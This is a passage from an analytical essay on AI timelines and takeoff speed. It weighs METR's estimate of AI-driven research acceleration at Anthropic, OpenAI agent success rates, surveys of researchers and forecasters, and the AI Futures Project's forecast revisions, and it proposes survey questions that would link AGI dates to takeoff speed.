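Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect than METR estimated. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figures differ partly because the 12-fold one describes October, while METR's twofold one covers a whole year. Self-reports also tend to be too high. Experiments still need chips, however productive the staff become.

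METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers go faster too. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

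Anthropic and its assessors therefore disagree less than it first appears. Anthropic's private estimate of the acceleration in August was slightly below two, and METR's in November was about two, with wide margins. In a separate review of the August report (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Even a true doubling wouldn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself, which is the condition Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure.

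### Slower progress on everyday research tasks

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these rates for 2026:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what benchmarks suggest. By the spring, METR had estimated the best model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but in October OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

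In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts of a fast takeoff rest on misleading measurements. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. He finds that the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts.

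Whether OpenAI's figures show slow progress depends on how reliable an agent has to be. A rough calculation treats the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fits the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. The length of task that agents complete half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's older trends. But the length they complete 80% of the time rises only from 13 minutes to 16, because agents have become much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

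This calculation is fragile because it has only two points for each month, and it is especially fragile for tasks much shorter than two hours. Success rates in daily use can also understate progress because, as agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks and keep for themselves only what agents can't do at all. A benchmark avoids that problem because its tasks stay the same.

OpenAI's researchers still find the agents very valuable. When the company asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. In answer to a separate question about staff, they said they would give up 40% of their colleagues. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if a person can spot the failures quickly. That may be why Naam and METR seem to contradict each other. Most of the acceleration at Anthropic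 came from people using AI as an assistant, which doesn't require agents that can finish long tasks alone.

It also explains how *AI 2027* can look both too slow and too fast. Mowshowitz writes that the acceleration in research METR found is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that the length of time real agents can work by themselves is falling further and further behind it. If research can double in pace while people still check most of the work, the length of task that AI can complete alone is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. A much larger acceleration would probably require more autonomy, though, because people can check only so much. That level of autonomy also seems some way off outside AI companies. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI couldn't yet automate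 its jobs.

### What the competing views led people to expect

People who expected a gradual approach to AGI predicted years of useful AI before it, while those who expected a sudden takeoff predicted that AI would have little effect on research or the economy until shortly before superintelligence.

| Observation | Gradual approach | Quiet approach, then a sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies earn large and fast-growing revenues before AGI | Expected | Surprising, unless AGI needs a different method |
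| AI speeds up AI research before AGI | Expected | Surprising, unless AGI needs a different method |
| The best scores rise steadily for almost two years | Expected | Possible, if the threshold is still ahead |
| AI fails at many research tasks that take people a few hours | Possible, if the gap between useful AI and AGI is wide | Possible |

The first two observations favor the gradual view. Yudkowsky expected no advance sign of the change in the world economy, and there is still very little in total output. But the signs are clearer within the AI industry. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026.

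These revenues are better evidence that AI is useful than that its progress is accelerating. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of their combined revenue rises as Anthropic's share increases. For example, if one company starts at $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts at $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. The top score on a capability index can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

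The record is much less help in choosing between a slow takeoff and one that is gradual but fast. The two differ in what happens after AI starts to speed up research. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and stays there, progress follows a steeper straight line. In a fast takeoff, the pace would keep doubling at shorter and shorter intervals. Mowshowitz recounts that estimates of the speedup rose during the autumn of 2026, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9. But these estimates share most of their data, and METR's margin of error is wide enough to include all three.

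Forecasters had mostly expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. In 2023, Davidson guessed that the factor would be about 1.3 by the time AI could readily automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks. If AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.8, either AI reached that point before most people noticed, or it helps AI research more than its usefulness elsewhere would suggest.

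The fixed-difficulty argument depends on early AI doing useful research, so it is stronger if AI speeds up research by a larger factor. In the small model with an AGI of difficulty 10, AGI arrives 2.2 years sooner at a factor of 1.8 if AI becomes useful after four units of progress instead of nine. At a factor of 1.3, the same change brings AGI forward by about 1.2 years. The measurements at Anthropic therefore support the claim that a gradual approach brings AGI forward, and they weaken the objection that early AI might not help researchers enough to matter.

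However, a stronger speed-up also shortens the remaining time to AGI. In the same example, with AI useful after four units, the remaining six units take 4.6 years at a factor of 1.3 and 3.3 years at a factor of 1.8. Someone who learned from METR's report that AI helps research more than expected should therefore expect both an earlier AGI and a faster approach to it. This is the only part of the recent record that gives some support to a link between early arrival and fast takeoff. It rests on one company's data, most of which outsiders can't see, and it concerns the years before AGI.

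None of this evidence bears on the takeoff that Byrnes expects, which starts with a different kind of AI from language models. That kind of AI would produce no revenue or benchmark scores until very late, so people would see language models improve steadily whether or not he is right.

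## What experts and forecasters expect

Researchers and forecasters have published thousands of predictions about when human-level AI will arrive, but far fewer about how long takeoff will last, and hardly any that connect the two.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of a survey that the organization also ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI because machines must outperform people, not just match them, and must do so at physical tasks as well as cognitive ones.

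In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Their combined forecast, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continues without disruption.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, so most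 of the change came after 2022.

The answers depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts got a 50% date of 2042 when it asked when machines could do every task, but 2098 when it asked when they could take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates are 56 years apart, and it would be a mistake to read them as the start and end of a transition.

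The sample may also be biased, in either direction. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like this may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

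AI Impacts also asks researchers about speed. In its 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence. A quarter of respondents gave at least 25%, and another quarter gave 1% or less. In the 2022 survey, the median chance of this happening within 30 years of that milestone was 60%. So the typical researcher expected a slow takeoff, even counting from when AI had already overtaken most workers.

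These results don't show whether the researchers who expected an early date also expected a fast takeoff. The headline results list the date and the speed separately, and AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of the questions, so only some respondents answer both. Anyone with the individual answers could compare the two for those respondents.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a much smaller survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted between October 1 and 9, 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. For AI that improves itself with little human help, the figures were 26% and 21%. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed.

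The share of these researchers who expect AGI within two years is almost equal to the share who expect self-improving AI in that time. This fits the gradual view better than the view that self-improvement begins only after AGI. It's weak evidence, because the sample is small and about half of the respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

### Forecasting panels and Metaculus

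The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of experts on similar questions. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey of April and May 2026, which required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

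This question is about what the panel will think, which isn't quite the same as when AGI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the other panelists will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of wording before. In comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that a report had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The institute corrected the report.

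The panel also forecast METR's time horizons. The median expert expected that by 2030, AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take people eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters therefore expect AI to reach this level about 19 years before AGI, which implies a long approach to AGI but leaves open what happens afterward.

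Superforecasters may have learned from earlier mistakes. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to trust company heads about takeoff, because nobody's takeoff forecasts have been tested yet.

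Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has separate questions about when a "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" will arrive. On July 26, 2026, the median date was August 2028 for the weaker system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. The weaker system has to pass several tests, including a school mathematics exam and a video game. The stronger one also has to control a robot that can assemble a model car.

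The two dates are about four years apart, but this isn't a forecast of takeoff, because neither system has to be superintelligent and part of the four years could come from slow progress in robotics. Another Metaculus question comes closer, because forecasters directly estimate how many months will pass between a weakly general AI and the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions. The median is therefore an estimate of the gap itself. But that gap starts from the weaker system, and the combined forecast doesn't show whether the people who gave short gaps also expected early dates.

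### Why two median dates don't give the length of takeoff

The gap between the median date for AGI and the median date for superintelligence can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual gaps, because the forecaster with the median AGI date may not have the median superintelligence date. The table shows two cases with three imaginary forecasters. In both cases, their AGI dates are 2028, 2030 and 2032, and their superintelligence dates are 2033, 2036 and 2045, but the dates are paired differently.

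| Forecaster | AGI | Superintelligence (case A) | Takeoff (case A) | Superintelligence (case B) | Takeoff (case B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years | 2045 | 17 years |
| Ben | 2030 | 2036 | 6 years | 2033 | 3 years |
| Chloe | 2032 | 2045 | 13 years | 2036 | 4 years |
| Median | 2030 | 2036 | 6 years | 2036 | 4 years |

The median dates for the two milestones are six years apart in both cases, but the median takeoff is six years in case A and four in case B. The correlation between AGI date and takeoff length also changes direction. The forecaster with the earliest AGI date expects the fastest takeoff in case A and the slowest in case B. If a survey published only the dates for each milestone, readers couldn't distinguish these cases, however many people answered it.

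The same problem affects a single person's forecast. A forecaster may be unsure when AGI and superintelligence will arrive, and you can't tell from their two median dates whether they expect a fast takeoff if AGI comes early.

An average of forecasters' dates for superintelligence leaves out people who expect AGI but doubt that superintelligence will ever follow, because they can't give a date. This makes takeoff look shorter than the whole group expects. Asking for the chance of superintelligence within a certain number of years includes them, because they can answer "zero".

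### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

The AI Futures Project has published forecasts of both timelines and takeoff speeds several times since 2025, so its revisions show whether the two moved together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo had recently moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario takes about a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence.

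By December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032. According to Longterm Wiki, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one.

The group's new model also had a slower takeoff. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色's article for the Japanese trade press, gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The gap is just over three years, but subtracting one date from the other is only a rough guide to the length of a typical takeoff.

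The dates and the takeoff changed for partly different reasons. With Lifland's median settings, the model's date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later. About two years of that delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The need for chips to run experiments added about a year, and slower growth in chips and staff added another. New estimates for time horizons and other settings accounted for the rest. Takeoff slowed mainly because the group found a new way to estimate how fast AI's research taste improves. Both changes reflected a more modest view of how much automation speeds up research.

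In February 2026, the group tried a simpler method. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. If everything continued at 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would last about 16 months. But this method assumes that a later takeoff is also a slower one, because it stretches the years before takeoff and the takeoff by the same factor.

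In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, because time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder might need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take people one year, rather than three. These are reasons to expect automated coding sooner, but they have little bearing on how fast AI will improve afterward.

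In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also began using how much AI speeds up software engineers to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. They subtract one from the speedup, estimate how often the remainder doubles, and project the doubling forward. For example, if AI makes engineers three times as fast, the remainder is two. After one doubling, the remainder is four and engineers are five times as fast.

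The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) infer from the report that AI's help has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. (This attributes 80% of a doubling to AI and assumes that the causes multiply, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

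All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates of the group, had given an even chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group compared several methods:

| Method | Median or projected date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
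| Self-reported gains in productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's levels of automation keep rising on trend | Late 2027 |
| The extra speedup from each point on Epoch AI's index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rows use data from Anthropic or reports by its staff. The last row also depends on rare runs of a model that failed to predict the current speedup. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

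Their new forecast implies a fast takeoff as well as an early one. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In their model, a superhuman AI researcher comes first. None existed when they wrote, so to meet that date, the broader system would have to follow the researcher within 14 months. In December 2025, Lifland gave only a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year. The two forecasts cover different intervals, so it is unclear exactly how much faster he now expects takeoff to be.

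The group's forecasts moved toward a later arrival and a slower takeoff in 2025, then toward an earlier arrival and an apparently faster takeoff in November 2026. The spring update in between mainly changed the dates, because of evidence that was only about coding and had little to do with takeoff. We would expect this pattern if the group's view of how much AI helps research drives both forecasts. The pattern also reflects the thinking of only a few people, who built the link between timelines and takeoff into some of their models.

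Other forecasters reacted to the same report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people who worry about such risks still think the worst dangers are a few years away rather than a few months. The AI safety community is small and its members read the same evidence, so when several of them revise their forecasts in the same week, the revisions count for less than the same number of independent judgments.

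### A weaker definition of AGI makes takeoff look longer

People who predict the earliest arrival of AGI often define it less demandingly. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that this is especially common among those who expect AGI within one or two years, and that it makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

For example, suppose two people agree that AI will be able to do most routine office work in 2027, match professionals at essentially everything in 2031, and become superintelligent in 2032. If one uses "AGI" to mean the AI of 2027 and the other uses it to mean the AI of 2031, the first will report a five-year takeoff and the second a one-year takeoff. A survey would record an early date with a slow takeoff and a later date with a fast one, even though both people expect the same future.

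The Cybernews survey probably contains many answers of the first kind. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a weaker standard than doing essentially all cognitive tasks. Based on the percentages, 23 respondents thought AGI already existed, but only six thought superintelligence did. So at least 17 of the 23 gave the earliest possible date for AGI without saying that superintelligence had also arrived. They may have expected a slow takeoff, or had in mind a system that still falls well short of a human professional.

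Cotra expects slower takeoffs to go with later dates for automated science. People with early dates may therefore expect faster progress, but if they also use weaker definitions of human-level AI, their estimates of the time from there to superintelligence will be longer. These two effects could cancel out in a survey, making their takeoff estimates the same as everyone else's.

The end point can cause the same confusion, since some people would count a large group of AGIs as a superintelligence and others wouldn't. A survey therefore has to define both points, or at least ask respondents which definitions they are using.

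### Questions that would measure the link

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts when AGI will arrive and how soon afterward AI will do half of knowledge work, but he doesn't connect the two forecasts. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge work within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance within ten.

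His forecast is an example of this missing information, although his gap concerns how fast AI spreads through the economy rather than how fast it becomes superintelligent. He doesn't give separate odds of a short gap for an AGI that arrives in 2027 and one that arrives in 2045, so his published numbers don't show whether he thinks an early arrival makes a short gap more likely. He also calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and lists it as a reason why AGI might come earlier than he expects, so early arrival and fast takeoff could be correlated in his forecast.

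A survey could measure this by asking each person for a joint forecast. After defining AGI and superintelligence by specific tasks, it could ask for the chance that AGI arrives before 2030, between 2030 and 2040, or later. For each period, it could then ask for the chance that superintelligence follows within one year, within five years, or never. The following answers would show a belief that early AGI goes with fast takeoff:

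| If AGI arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Chance of superintelligence within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 30% | 60% |
| Between 2030 and 2040 | 40% | 40% |
| After 2040, or never | 30% | 20% if it arrives |

If this person learned that AGI would arrive before 2030, they should raise their chance of a one-year takeoff from at most 40% to 60%. If every row were 40%, learning the date shouldn't change their estimate.

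The answers have to come from the same person, because a correlation between people can be misleading. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI around 2030 and gives a 60% chance of a fast takeoff, whenever AGI arrives. Another expects AGI around 2050 and gives a 20% chance, also regardless of the date. The forecaster with the earlier date gives the higher chance of a fast takeoff, but neither thinks that learning the date should change the estimate of takeoff speed. They may disagree about how hard AI research is, or one may be more optimistic about technology in general.

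The joint forecast only measures what people would infer about takeoff speed from the date AGI arrives. Governments would need to ask what would happen if they changed that date. A survey could ask how the chance of a fast takeoff would change if a treaty delayed AGI by five years, and whether chip production would continue during the delay.

Repeating the survey with the same people would also show how they revise their forecasts. If a report like METR's led most of them to expect AGI earlier but didn't change their odds of a fast takeoff in each row, any change in their overall forecast would come from the date alone. If the odds in every row rose too, they would have learned something about takeoff from the report beyond what the date implied.
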